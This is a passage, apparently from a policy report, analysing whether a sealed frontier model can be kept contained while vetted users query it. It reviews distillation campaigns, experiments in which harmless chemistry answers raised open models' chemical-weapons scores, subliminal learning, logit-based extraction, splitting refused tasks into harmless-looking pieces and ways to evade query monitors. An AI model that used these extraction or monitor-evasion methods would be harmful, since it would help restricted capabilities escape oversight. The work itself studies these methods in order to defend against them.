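Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, is more cautious. Toner testified to the Senate in April that the extent of the campaigns suggests at least some benefit, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies are so close behind American ones. Chinese researchers make real advances of their own, and people also steal secrets or carry them from one employer to another. Distillation can speed up or replace parts of training, mostly by supplying data,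 but nobody can steal a whole model with it.

The timing gives Toner some support. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch AI's capability index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. So most of the narrowing happened by around late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the gap then widened while the campaigns continued. Earlier campaigns may have escaped notice. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 only 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with the claim that Moonshot distilled Fable 5, but also with good engineering. SCSP warns that the convergence doesn't show what caused it.

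Distillation most likely gave these companies a real but moderate advantage, though probably nobody outside them knows its size. This shouldn't reassure a custodian very much. The companies also had large clusters and many researchers who were free to improve their methods, and a halt would restrict both. Outputs from a sealed model could then account for a much larger share of the remaining progress, even if they contributed no more in absolute terms.

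### Commercial services and a vetted few

All of these campaigns targeted commercial services with millions of users, where a company could obtain thousands of accounts and hide its requests among everyone else's. A custodian with 200 vetted users can check each person and easily notice if total use doubles, and a user it excludes can't open another account. Copying on Alibaba's scale is impossible with so few users.

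Some evidence suggests that restricting access helps. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports attacks by seven Chinese laboratories since the company's February announcement, all on generally available models. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. The access rules may have kept the laboratories out, but the laboratories also had less reason to try, since they could get very good models elsewhere. In a halt, the sealed model might be the only one worth the effort.

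The signs that exposed the campaigns would be less useful to a custodian. Anthropic looks for huge volumes of repetitive requests focused on a few valuable abilities. Users whose approved job is to find software flaws would also send repetitive requests about one valuable ability. And a user who needs only 9.7 million tokens can stay within the normal volume.

One account can also serve several people. Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for poxvirus research, and found that it belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Companies that distil models have also bought records of other people's conversations with those models, which Martindale considers harder to stop than direct attacks. For a sealed model, the equivalent records are whatever approved users keep on their own computers.

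Finally, the small number of users may grow. Anthropic has announced that it will add about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the original partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defensive security work. If 200 organisations each gave 100 employees access to a sealed model, and each employee made 100 queries a day, the model would answer 2 million queries a day. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would take eight days instead of 800.

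## Whether permitted subjects carry restricted capabilities

The narrow training set of 9.7 million tokens comes from the most direct test of whether answers on a permitted subject can teach a restricted skill. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, answer 5,000 harmless chemistry questions. They fine-tuned open models on the answers and tested those models on eight chemical weapons tasks that Claude's safeguards are meant to block. The open models got better at these tasks, even though an inspector who read all 5,000 exchanges would have found only permitted use.

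The open models were versions that others had already altered to never refuse, so training couldn't raise their scores just by making them more willing to answer.

### Performance gap recovered

The measure of improvement was the performance gap recovered, the share of the gap between a weak and a strong model that training on the strong model's outputs closes:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{m_{\text{trained}} - m_{\text{weak}}}{m_{\text{strong}} - m_{\text{weak}}}$$

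Here $m$ is the score on a task. Suppose the weak model scores 2, the strong model scores 6, and the weak model scores 3.6 after training. Training has recovered 1.6 points of the 4-point gap, or 40%. A trained model that scored 7 would have recovered 125%, and one that got worse would have a negative percentage. In the experiment, the strong model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its safeguards bypassed, and the results are averages over the eight tasks.

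Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, gained the most, recovering 38.8% of the gap. A Llama model with 8 billion weights gained the least, at 24.7%. Training the same models on harmless answers they had written themselves, or on chemistry textbooks, improved them little or made them worse. The gain therefore didn't come from additional training alone or from textbook information.

The same Llama model did better with a stronger teacher, recovering 71.1% of the gap when Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, wrote the harmless answers. That gap is still measured against the older Claude, not Opus. In the example above, recovering 71% means scoring 4.84. If Opus itself scored 7.5, the student would have closed only 52% of the distance to it. The absolute level matters more to a custodian. Harmless answers from one model brought an open model most of the way to the level of what had been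 a leading model less than a year before.

### How close the permitted subject has to be

Kaunismaa and colleagues also varied the subject of the questions, always using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher and the larger Llama model as the student.

| Subject of the training answers | Gap recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, excluding the chemicals in the test | 50.9 |
| Harmless practical questions in the closest branch of chemistry | 33.7 |
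| Other harmless questions in that branch | 28.6 |
| Biology | 16.9 |
| A different branch of chemistry | 11.2 |
| Practical questions in that different branch | 7.4 |

Refusing the forbidden questions removed only about a third of the gain, much less than moving to a more distant subject did. The distant answers were similar in length and format to the close ones, so the student must have learned more than Claude's style. The harmless rows have standard errors of three to five points, so the order of the last three means little.

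Strict filtering reduced leakage less than distance from the restricted subject did. One guarded version of Claude refused 99.92% of the original harmless questions, which would make it useless to an honest chemist. With a different set of harmless questions, its answers still let the student recover 49.0%, about the same as answers from an unguarded model.

A custodian could prevent most of this leakage by permitting only subjects far from the restricted ones, but that would exclude many of the uses that justify keeping a sealed model at all. The water utility's engineer, for example, wants help finding and repairing a flaw. Finding a flaw to repair it is probably much closer to finding one to exploit it than any two rows in the table are to each other, though nobody has run the same experiment on software.

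The student seems to have gained general competence in chemistry more than specific facts it lacked. On four of the tasks, the researchers checked how often its answers contained a correct overall plan. Training raised the share of answers that did from 0% to 11% on one task, lowered it from 23% to 0% on another, and barely changed it on the other two. When the researchers supplied the plan, the trained student generally used it at least as well as the untrained one.

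These results come from eight tasks judged by another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its preferences matched those of human experts in 88% of 120 comparisons, but always choosing the longer answer would have matched 72%, and the judge caught only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted. A good score also doesn't mean that the instructions would work. All the models are old by now. Today's open models start from a higher level and today's teachers are better, so the size of the effect in late 2026 is unknown. The effect is unlikely to have disappeared, since each newer teacher from both Anthropic and OpenAI produced a better student.

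### Reasoning habits travel further

The results for mathematics differ from those for chemistry. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), on-policy distillation on programming or science questions generally also made student models better at mathematics, although none of the questions were mathematical. The teacher's model family mattered more than the subject of the questions.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) reports that Qwen models trained on science answers improved by similar amounts whether the answers were right or wrong, and that they also improved at mathematics. Wrong answers are a poor source of facts, so the models probably learned a way of working through problems.

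Some of this gain doesn't need a teacher. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning alone, and the model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four subjects it was trained on. Its scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless it was trained on logic or puzzles. The mathematical ability was apparently there already, and almost any training in reasoning brought it out. A custodian can't contain that kind of ability by restricting the subject, but it is also the kind outsiders can most easily develop without a sealed model.

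### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from data unrelated to that trait, which is called subliminal learning. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the model on them. The second copy then tended to name the owl as its favourite animal. The transfer worked when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

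Cloud and colleagues' explanation, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise, depends on the shared starting point. In simplified form, let $\theta$ be the weights of the original model and $\theta + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. For some unrelated prompt, let $J$ be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce that difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Multiplying this step by $\Delta$ tells us whether it leads toward the teacher:

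$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about. If the student has different starting weights, one $J$ belongs to the teacher and the other to the student, so the result is no longer a square and may have either sign.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a skill, which concerns a custodian more than a preference such as loving owls. They taught a Qwen model to count letters in a text, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then trained a copy of the original model on this teacher's answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions, after removing everything about letters or spelling. The copy's accuracy rose to 59.8%, closing 48% of the gap with the teacher. This run trained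 only certain parts of the network, which isn't standard practice. When training covered more of the network, accuracy reached 44.1%, while a control trained on the untaught model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The sealed service with 200 users would release 11,000 answers in just over half a day.

A skill that the student lacked entirely was much harder to pass on. The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill no model could have picked up from existing text. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the teacher scored 0.92. A student trained on unrelated text scored 0.00 from the text alone and 0.38 when it also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. That 0.38 isn't far above the 0.27 that a simple linear formula achieves.

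### Public relatives of a sealed model

A custodian should expect more hidden transfer if outsiders have a model with the same origins. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a Nemotron model, which has a different base, its accuracy went from 9.8% to 9.5%. The same model reached 80.9% when they taught it to count letters directly, so it could learn the skill. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

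But the shared start isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials with Pythia, a family of small open models made for research. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students came to prefer the chosen animal more strongly than any control did, and the typical rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% did, with a typical rise of 0.8 points.

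Preferences passed between models more easily through token probabilities, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this preference was visible in the probabilities, which can favour "bear" even where the text never mentions one. When the researchers removed the animal names from the probabilities, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

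Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that the effect is robust even between identical models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights instead of all of them. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the instructions it had trained with, and in 12.9% with no instructions. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while training all the weights of a small model, so the paper's title overstates the result, but an effect this fragile would be an unreliable way to steal a skill.

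Deliberately selecting data works more reliably across models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that takes ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps those for which a secret instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the better answer. Training on those pairs gives the instructed trait to students unrelated to the teacher. A sealed model that selects from other people's training data could therefore pass on traits without writing any of the data, but this evidence doesn't show that it could pass on difficult skills.

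Some sealed models will have public relatives. DeepSeek published both R1 and the base model it was trained from. If a government sealed a more capable model trained from that base, anyone could already download a student with the right starting weights. The draft treaty could allow such a model, because it permits limited further training of existing models. A model trained from scratch, with no published versions, would be much safer to seal in this respect. The custodian can check the developer's records to find out which kind it has, and should count stolen copies of earlier versions as relatives too.

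### Combining answers to unrelated prompts

Token probabilities create another problem, because a model's responses to different prompts are related. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) considered a table of a model's logits, with a row for every prompt and columns for the possible continuations. They found that such tables have approximately low rank in a range of open models, which means that weighted sums of a limited number of rows can approximate any other row.

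Here is a tiny invented table of this kind, with one entry missing:

| Prompt | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 | Continuation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompt A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Unrelated prompt B | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Target prompt | 2 | 3 | ? |

In the first two columns, the target's row equals half of A plus all of B. The missing entry should therefore be 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, which can be calculated without asking the model for it.

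Golowich and colleagues used this to continue 50 Wikipedia passages with a 1-billion-weight model. While generating the text, they queried the model only on prompts made of scrambled tokens. The continuations clearly reflected the target passages, though they were only 15 tokens long. The predictions were closer to the model's real ones than those of an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

The researchers found the right proportions by querying the target prompt itself, which supplied the two known entries in the bottom row. This is a serious limitation for a sealed model, because a custodian who refuses the prompt wouldn't release those entries either. Golowich and colleagues expect that a weaker open model could supply the proportions, since different models' tables have a similar structure, but they left this for future work.

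They also proved that if a model's table had exactly low rank, someone who could request logits could efficiently learn a close copy of the model. Learning a close copy from sampled text alone is infeasible in the worst case under a standard cryptographic assumption. Real models have only approximately low rank, so the proof doesn't cover them directly, but it is a good reason to withhold token probabilities.

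Repeated sampling would still reveal the probabilities, as in the fever example, but slowly. Estimating a token probability of 0.1 with a typical relative error of 10% takes about 900 samples, and those cover only one position after one prompt. Rarer tokens take more. The method needs such estimates for many prompts at every step, so a custodian can make it completely impractical at the scale of a small service by returning only text.

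Probabilities can also expose particular items that a model has memorised. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), student models trained on a teacher's probabilities learned some of the items the teacher had memorised, even though the researchers had left those items out of the students' training.

### When a suppressed ability stays behind

A model's outputs don't carry everything it could be made to do. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used several known methods to suppress its Korean. Such suppression is usually shallow, and a little more training on Korean text restored the ability. But when they trained a new, randomly initialized model on the suppressed model's outputs, it learned English but not the hidden Korean. When later trained on Korean, it learned slowly,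 in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen any.

The result was similar in arithmetic, where the student models learned addition and subtraction but not most of the multiplication and division suppressed in the teacher. This held even though the students had very broad access to the teacher's outputs and were trained to match its full token probabilities. One suppression method worked less well in arithmetic, apparently because it had damaged the permitted skills and left more of the forbidden ones intact.

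How fast a model relearned Korean again depended on its starting weights. When Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model to imitate a model that had never learned Korean, its outputs became almost identical to that model's, but it relearned Korean fast. The ability had remained in its own weights rather than coming through another model's outputs. They also tried intermediate starting points by shrinking the suppressed model's weights and adding random noise before training it on the outputs. The more they damaged the weights, the more slowly the model relearned Korean.

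This result is encouraging for a custodian, and it is compatible with the chemistry experiment because the two setups differed. The suppressed model made no visible use of its Korean when it wrote English. Claude presumably used everything it knew about chemistry when it answered harmless chemistry questions, and its safeguards only controlled which questions it answered. The student models also differed, since Llama already knew a good deal of chemistry and Lee and colleagues' new models knew nothing.

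A custodian might therefore suppress the most dangerous abilities before opening the sealed model to users, instead of relying on refusals. Student models with unrelated starting weights would then probably learn little of the suppressed abilities. The evidence comes mostly from models with 100 million weights, and in one test the partly damaged version lowered a 2-billion-weight model's score on a general knowledge exam by about five points. Suppression also can't help where the permitted work needs the dangerous ability, as searching for software flaws does.

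### Which capabilities travel with which outputs

The risk depends on what the custodian releases and what the recipient already has.

| Output | Student with the sealed model's base | Unrelated student |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a subject close to the restricted one | No direct test, but probably at least as much as an unrelated student | 25% to 39% of the gap in the main chemistry test |
| Text on a distant subject | Traits, and skills the student already has in part | General reasoning, but little specialist skill |
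| Token probabilities on a distant subject | Also part of an entirely new skill | Simple preferences, and sometimes general reasoning |

The top row should worry a custodian most, because it needs neither a public relative nor token probabilities and involves the answers that users come for. Withholding probabilities and checking the model's ancestry are easy precautions against the other two. Neither would have changed the result of the chemistry experiment, where ordinary text went from Claude to models built by other companies.

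## Why proof of permitted use is not proof of containment

In the chemistry experiment, every query was permitted, so more careful inspection wouldn't have kept the student model from acquiring the restricted skill. Checking whether use is permitted doesn't test whether the skill is contained.

### Two separate conditions

For each query $i$, let $u_i$ be the user, $g_i$ the declared purpose, $q_i$ the text of the query and $a_i$ the answer. Let $R$ equal 1 if an exchange meets the custodian's rules and 0 if it doesn't. All use is permitted if

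$$R(u_i, g_i, q_i, a_i) = 1 \quad \text{for every query } i$$

Containment is about groups outside the facility. For such a group $S$, let $A_S$ be all the answers that ever reach it, directly or through other people. Let $C(S, A)$ be the best the group can do on restricted tasks if it has the answers in $A$. Containment requires

$$C(S, A_S) - C(S, \varnothing) \le \tau \quad \text{for every group } S$$

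where $\tau$ is the largest gain the custodian will tolerate. On the strict definition it is zero.

An inspector with a complete, tamper-proof query log can check permitted use one entry at a time. But the log doesn't record which answers end up with the same group or what that group could already do, and containment depends on both.

Even permitted use is hard to verify. Scher considers running classifiers over every prompt, tool call and output on monitored chips. Many companies already do this for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder.

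Suppose a custodian does prove that every use of the model was permitted. Twenty approved users at different firms each collect 3,000 worked repairs over a month, all for their own firm's software. The firms might install the repairs and do nothing else with them. But all twenty might employ the same contractor, who keeps copies and trains a model on the 60,000 repairs. The custodian's log would be identical in both cases, and every entry would be a permitted use.

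Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They distinguish a linkable group, the requests that a service can tell belong together, from an access coalition, the requests whose answers end up with the same party. Suppose several answers together complete a harmful task, but they went to different linkable groups, none of which could complete it alone. The same log is then possible whether or not the groups pool their answers.

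Further analysis of the log can't show whether capability has leaked. Classifier scores, summaries and even the model's internal activations are all computed from the same requests, so they would be the same either way. The custodian needs evidence from outside the log, such as who employs whom or what happened to the answers.

Without that evidence, the custodian can only refuse more queries. Sun and colleagues collected 91 programming tasks that AI models refuse to do, divided them into 365 harmless-looking pieces, and gathered 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. They considered an ideal monitor that knows exactly what each answer would enable but can't tell honest requests from dishonest ones. To stop every task, it would have to refuse at least 1,998 of the honest requests, or 17.5%. A monitor that also knew who was pooling answers wouldn't have to refuse any honest requests.

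Each of these tasks needs only two to six answers. A training set usually needs thousands, which gives a custodian more to notice.

### Reuse after delivery

People can declare a purpose honestly and later find another use for the answer. Suppose a hospital asks the sealed model to explain 2,000 difficult diagnoses for its junior doctors. Three years later, the hospital sells its teaching archive, including those explanations, to a company that trains medical models. The declared purpose was true when the custodian released the answers, so there was nothing for the custodian to catch.

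*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a comparison of defences against distillation, assumes that a provider can't inspect what people do with its responses. Usage control, a field of computer security, tries to address this problem. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023) describes it as an extension of access control that keeps monitoring data after someone has received access. Modern versions also try to stop data from leaving the monitored system, because the monitoring ends there. But an engineer who reads a flaw report on a monitored screen can still explain the flaw to a colleague in conversation. *Confidentiality enforcement by hybrid control of information flows* (2017) similarly distinguishes controlling who may read data from controlling the information that an owner's partners gain from it, and it calls the second problem largely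 unsolved.

Old answers can also become more dangerous without anyone sending another query, because a more capable student needs fewer examples. If outside models keep improving, $C(S, A_S)$ can rise while $A_S$ stays the same. An archive that a custodian correctly judged harmless might therefore be dangerous five years later.

### Accumulation

A training set can consist entirely of answers that are harmless one at a time. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, describe someone who controls $K$ accounts and sends $T$ queries from each. The student trains on all $KT$ answers. If the answers are independent, the gap between the student's error on its training data and its error on new data shrinks roughly as

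$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}}$$

A custodian that checks each user separately sees only $T$. In the example of the shared contractor, $T$ is 3,000 and $K$ is 20, so pooling makes the gap about 4.5 times smaller than it would be for one firm, although no firm has sent a single extra query. (Strictly, the formula gives an upper limit on the gap.)

One might hope to give each answer a leakage score and stop when the total gets too high. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, work out what this would involve. They consider someone who wants the answer to a restricted question. If that person gives the correct answer a probability of $p_0$ before using the model and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

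$$p_1 \ln \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The factor $p_1$ keeps the leakage small when a person is still almost sure of the wrong answer, because that person hasn't gained much. Going from 10% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.98, while going from 0.1% to 0.9%, the same ninefold increase, gives only 0.02.

Suppose someone starts with four equally likely candidates, and each answer from the sealed model raises the odds of the correct one by half. The first answer takes the probability from 25% to 33%, a leakage of 0.096. A reviewer with a limit of 0.1 per answer would approve it. Ten such answers take the probability to 95%, and their combined leakage is 1.27. That is more than ten times the first answer's leakage, because the measure gives more weight to higher final probabilities.

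In this example every answer happened to point the right way. For the average over all the answers a model might give, Glukhov and colleagues proved a limit. If no single answer can leak more than $\epsilon$ on average, then for $k$ answers

$$\text{total leakage} \le k\epsilon + \text{a term for dependence between the answers}$$

The extra term is zero if the answers are independent of one another given the truth about the restricted question. This assumes the defence handles each query without access to earlier ones, as it must when people can start fresh conversations.

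The $\epsilon$ in this limit is a worst case over every question someone might ask and every starting belief the custodian considers possible, so the custodian has to assume something about what outsiders already know. Checking combinations of queries directly would avoid the simple sum, but the number of combinations quickly grows too large to check.

### What a leakage limit costs honest users

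Glukhov and colleagues also describe a defence that keeps to such a limit. The service returns the real answer with probability $t$ and a blank otherwise, where

$$t = \frac{\epsilon}{\text{worst-case leakage of one undefended answer}}$$

or 1 if that is smaller. An honest user gets a fraction $t$ of the usual benefit.

Suppose one undefended answer can leak at most 0.1, and the custodian allows a total of 0.5. With independent answers, $k$ queries leave $\epsilon = 0.5/k$ for each, so $t = 5/k$. If users send ten queries, half get a real answer on average. If they send 20,000, a day's traffic in the earlier example of a service with 200 users, 19,995 get a blank on average. The total permits about five real answers, however many queries users send. A custodian could apply the scheme only to sensitive subjects, but it would first have to know which subjects those are.

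A cleverer defence might do better, but not without limit. For any defence that keeps leakage per answer below $\epsilon$, Glukhov and colleagues show that the information an honest user gains is at most

$$\epsilon + H + I$$

$H$ is how uncertain someone who already knew the answer to the restricted question would still be about the honest user's question. $I$ is the information the model's answer gives in favour of permitted conclusions. The limit uses the restricted question and starting belief that make $H + I$ smallest.

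If a historian asks about medieval trade and the restricted question is about nerve agents, $H$ is large and the limit hardly matters. For the water utility's engineer, $H$ is close to zero, because anyone who knows how to attack the control program already knows where the flaw is. The engineer can still learn that parts of the program are safe, which counts toward $I$, but very little about where the flaw is.

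The measure has a serious limitation for a sealed model, because it deals with belief in the answer to a particular question, while a student model acquires a skill it can use on questions nobody listed. Nobody has a comparable formula for how much each answer adds to a skill.

Glukhov and colleagues compare this problem with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from records and release the rest, until researchers showed that a combination of ordinary details can still identify a person, especially when used alongside other sources. The later approach, differential privacy, limits how much the released results can reveal about any one person, but sacrifices some accuracy. An approved query log resembles the older method, since the custodian has examined each item but can't say much about what the items reveal together.

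### Identical content

Sometimes there is no difference to find in the text. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof and a developer who asks for the same proof as training data. Both want every step. If the custodian removes some steps, the developer has to do more work, but the researcher also gets a worse proof. A filter that checks only the query and the answer must treat the two requests the same way.

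The custodian can judge only by the user's identity and declared purpose. These help if the developer is an outsider who would fail vetting, but not if the researcher and the developer are colleagues or the same person.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines defences that try to recognise copying from the pattern of queries. It proves that, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest users work freely and reliably stop extraction, unless a particular cryptographic assumption is false. The result doesn't directly cover language models, which are not small decision trees, but it makes it unwise to count on a proof of security from watching queries.

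### Checking batches instead of single queries

The researcher probably wants one proof, while the developer wants thousands, so checking many queries together can find things that checking each query separately would miss. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but not when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it.

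The simplest improvement is to remember what each user has asked. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a monitor kept each user's most suspicious prompts, up to 30 from a history of up to 400. This improved detection, even for users who had sent mostly harmless prompts.

Comparing accounts reveals patterns that no single account would show. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that when one piece of software spreads requests over many accounts, some accounts tend to be busy at the same time and the total number of busy accounts stays unusually steady. The paper also reports that classifiers now ban tens of thousands of distillation accounts, often within two hours of an account starting a campaign, and wrongly flag fewer than 0.1%.

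In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) compared checks on separate accounts with checks on the whole population, using real chatbot conversations with 50 coordinated accounts hidden among the ordinary ones. Checks on separate accounts found a campaign in at most 1% of weeks. Checks on the whole population, tested on weeks not used to design them, found an undisguised campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

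That is a big improvement, but the coordinated accounts made up at least 14% of accounts in these tests. At 2.5% or less, which is at most five people in a service with 200 users, Khilar found no check that was both sensitive and reliable.

The checks also detected unusual concentration on one topic, whatever the reason. Honest groups that ran a standard mathematics test through several accounts set off one of the alarms about as often as distillation did. A sealed model's users have narrow approved jobs, so they might set it off every week.

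Khilar proves a limit that applies to any check of this sort. Suppose that in a fraction $\pi$ of weeks, some honest group sends queries with exactly the same statistical pattern as a campaign. If the custodian accepts false alarms in a fraction $\alpha$ of weeks, then

$$\text{chance of detecting the campaign in a week} \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If a check raises false alarms in 1% of weeks and a similar honest group is active in half of all weeks, the chance of detecting the campaign in a given week is at most 2%. Small differences between the campaign and honest users would raise that chance, and evidence from many weeks would add up. But the shared contractor never sends a query and only collects answers that honest users requested for honest reasons, so the log contains no campaign to detect.

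Detection can also come too late to prevent a leak. In the simulation in *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), the median delay in detecting distillation is about 90 days, because the sessions look much like those of a diligent person teaching themselves a subject. That is nearly as long as one dishonest user of the sealed service would need to collect the chemistry experiment's training set. Javaheri and colleagues think the batch checks companies use today probably find attacks only after they have happened. The custodian can still remove the user at that point, but the user keeps the answers already collected.

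### When verified use might be enough

A custodian could accept all of this and reply that containment doesn't have to be perfect. If a few vetted people use the model for narrow purposes and receive few answers, verified use might keep the gain below $\tau$, even though the verification doesn't prove it.

Some good evidence supports this reply. Sun and colleagues' worst results depend on attackers who can return under new identities as often as they like, while a custodian knows its users and can expel them. A single lead can also help an investigator considerably. When Khilar supplied 30% of the accounts in a campaign, the monitor could identify 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although it was also given the campaign's size.

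Hiding a campaign also made it less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on what each campaign would have collected. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 queries raised the student's score on a school mathematics test by 10.4 points. The campaigns that escaped every check raised it by at most 4.4 points, or 42% as much. But another student, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 questions and no more from 900. Disguised questions worked equally well for this student. These experiments used very small models, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones, but the difference between the two students probably will.

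The reply therefore holds only if the total number of answers, across all users and the whole life of the arrangement, is too small to teach the restricted skill to the best outside model. If the chemistry experiment's 9.7 million tokens were the limit for a ten-year halt, all the users together could receive fewer than three 1,000-token answers a day. Even that limit would be too high for short answers that convey a lot of useful information, such as a better training method or a grader's rankings, so the custodian would have to exclude those uses altogether.

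The permitted purpose also has to be far from the restricted skill. Narrowness alone isn't enough, as another of Khilar's results makes clear. Suppose a fraction $p$ of ordinary queries would be useful for training. Someone who sends $n$ queries gets about $pn$ useful answers just by behaving normally. The number they can add before a good monitor would be expected to notice is roughly

$$\sqrt{2p(1-p)\,n\ln(1/\alpha)}$$

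The table applies this to one user who sends 100 queries a day for a year, with $\alpha$ at 1%.

| Share of ordinary queries useful for training | Useful answers from normal behaviour | Extra useful answers before likely detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 550 | about 70 |
| 90% | 32,850 | about 170 |

The monitor limits only the last column. If the approved job is close to the restricted skill, nearly everything a user receives is useful training material, so the user doesn't need to hide anything.

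Finally, the answers have to stay with the people the custodian vetted. If those people publish the answers, others can train on them, however few users the custodian approved.

If the restricted skill were attacking software, a hospital that used the sealed model to check a few unusual prescriptions a day could probably meet all these conditions. However, a published model might check the prescriptions nearly as well. The water utility's engineer has a much better reason to want the sealed model, but the engineer's request is about the restricted skill itself, and the repair helps other utilities only if somebody passes it on.

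## Changing or narrowing the outputs

A custodian that can't tell honest users from dishonest ones can still change what all of them receive. An anti-distillation defence is a change to a model's outputs meant to make them poor training material while leaving them useful to readers. Jiang judges such a defence by two numbers:

$$\text{distillation effectiveness} = \frac{\text{score of a student trained on the defended outputs}}{\text{score of a student trained on the original outputs}}$$

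$$\text{cost to users} = 1 - \frac{\text{score of the defended outputs}}{\text{score of the original outputs}}$$

A custodian wants a defence that makes distillation much less effective while making the sealed model only slightly worse for users. Suppose a defence lowers a student's score from 60 to 30 and the sealed model's own score from 90 to 81. Distillation is then half as effective, and users get a model that scores 10% lower.

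Jiang tried paraphrasing a model's answers, replacing between 5% and 30% of them with plausible wrong ones, cutting them short, and removing the reasoning. Applying these changes at different strengths gave nine defences. A Qwen teacher with 14 billion weights answered 10,000 prompts, and a Qwen student with 7 billion weights trained on the defended answers. Jiang tested the student on mathematics, programming and conversation. Of the 27 results, 26 had a distillation effectiveness between 0.93 and 1.03. The exception was removing the reasoning, which made a big difference in mathematics.

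Degrading outputs harms honest users more than it hinders a student model trained on them. When 30% of the answers were wrong, the student's programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9. Training averages over thousands of answers, so the student can tolerate errors that would mislead a user relying on a single answer.

Jiang's ratio may make defences look weaker than they are, because it doesn't subtract the student's score before training. Suppose a student scores 60 before training, 66 after training on ordinary answers and 63 after training on defended ones. The defence has blocked half of the gain, but the ratio is 0.95. On the other hand, a more careful attacker would do better than Jiang's imaginary one, which asked each question once and trained on whatever came back.

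Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be evaluated without first specifying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by the number of queries, the number of different prompts, and the interface. Some interfaces, for example, let users write the beginning of the model's answer, a feature Anthropic removed from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Libon and colleagues found that small changes of this kind can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works.

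A custodian is better placed than a company to test a defence under the conditions its users will have, because it can set the number of queries, inspect the prompts and design the interface. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the interface.

### Withholding probabilities and reasoning traces

Withholding token probabilities is the easiest precaution. It blocks on-policy distillation in its usual form and greatly slows other methods that rely on probabilities. Most users would lose little. A hospital, for example, could still get a rough label such as "high" or "low" for how sure the model was of a diagnosis.

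Withholding reasoning takes away more of what users need, and it protects some subjects much better than others. In Jiang's test, a student model trained on mathematics answers without any working scored 31.4%, compared with 67.8% when the working was included. Its programming score didn't fall, because a program shows how it solves the problem. Withholding reasoning therefore gives the water utility's custodian little protection, because the repair the engineer came for is code. Jiang also removed the working from the answer itself, which a researcher who had asked for a proof would probably not accept.

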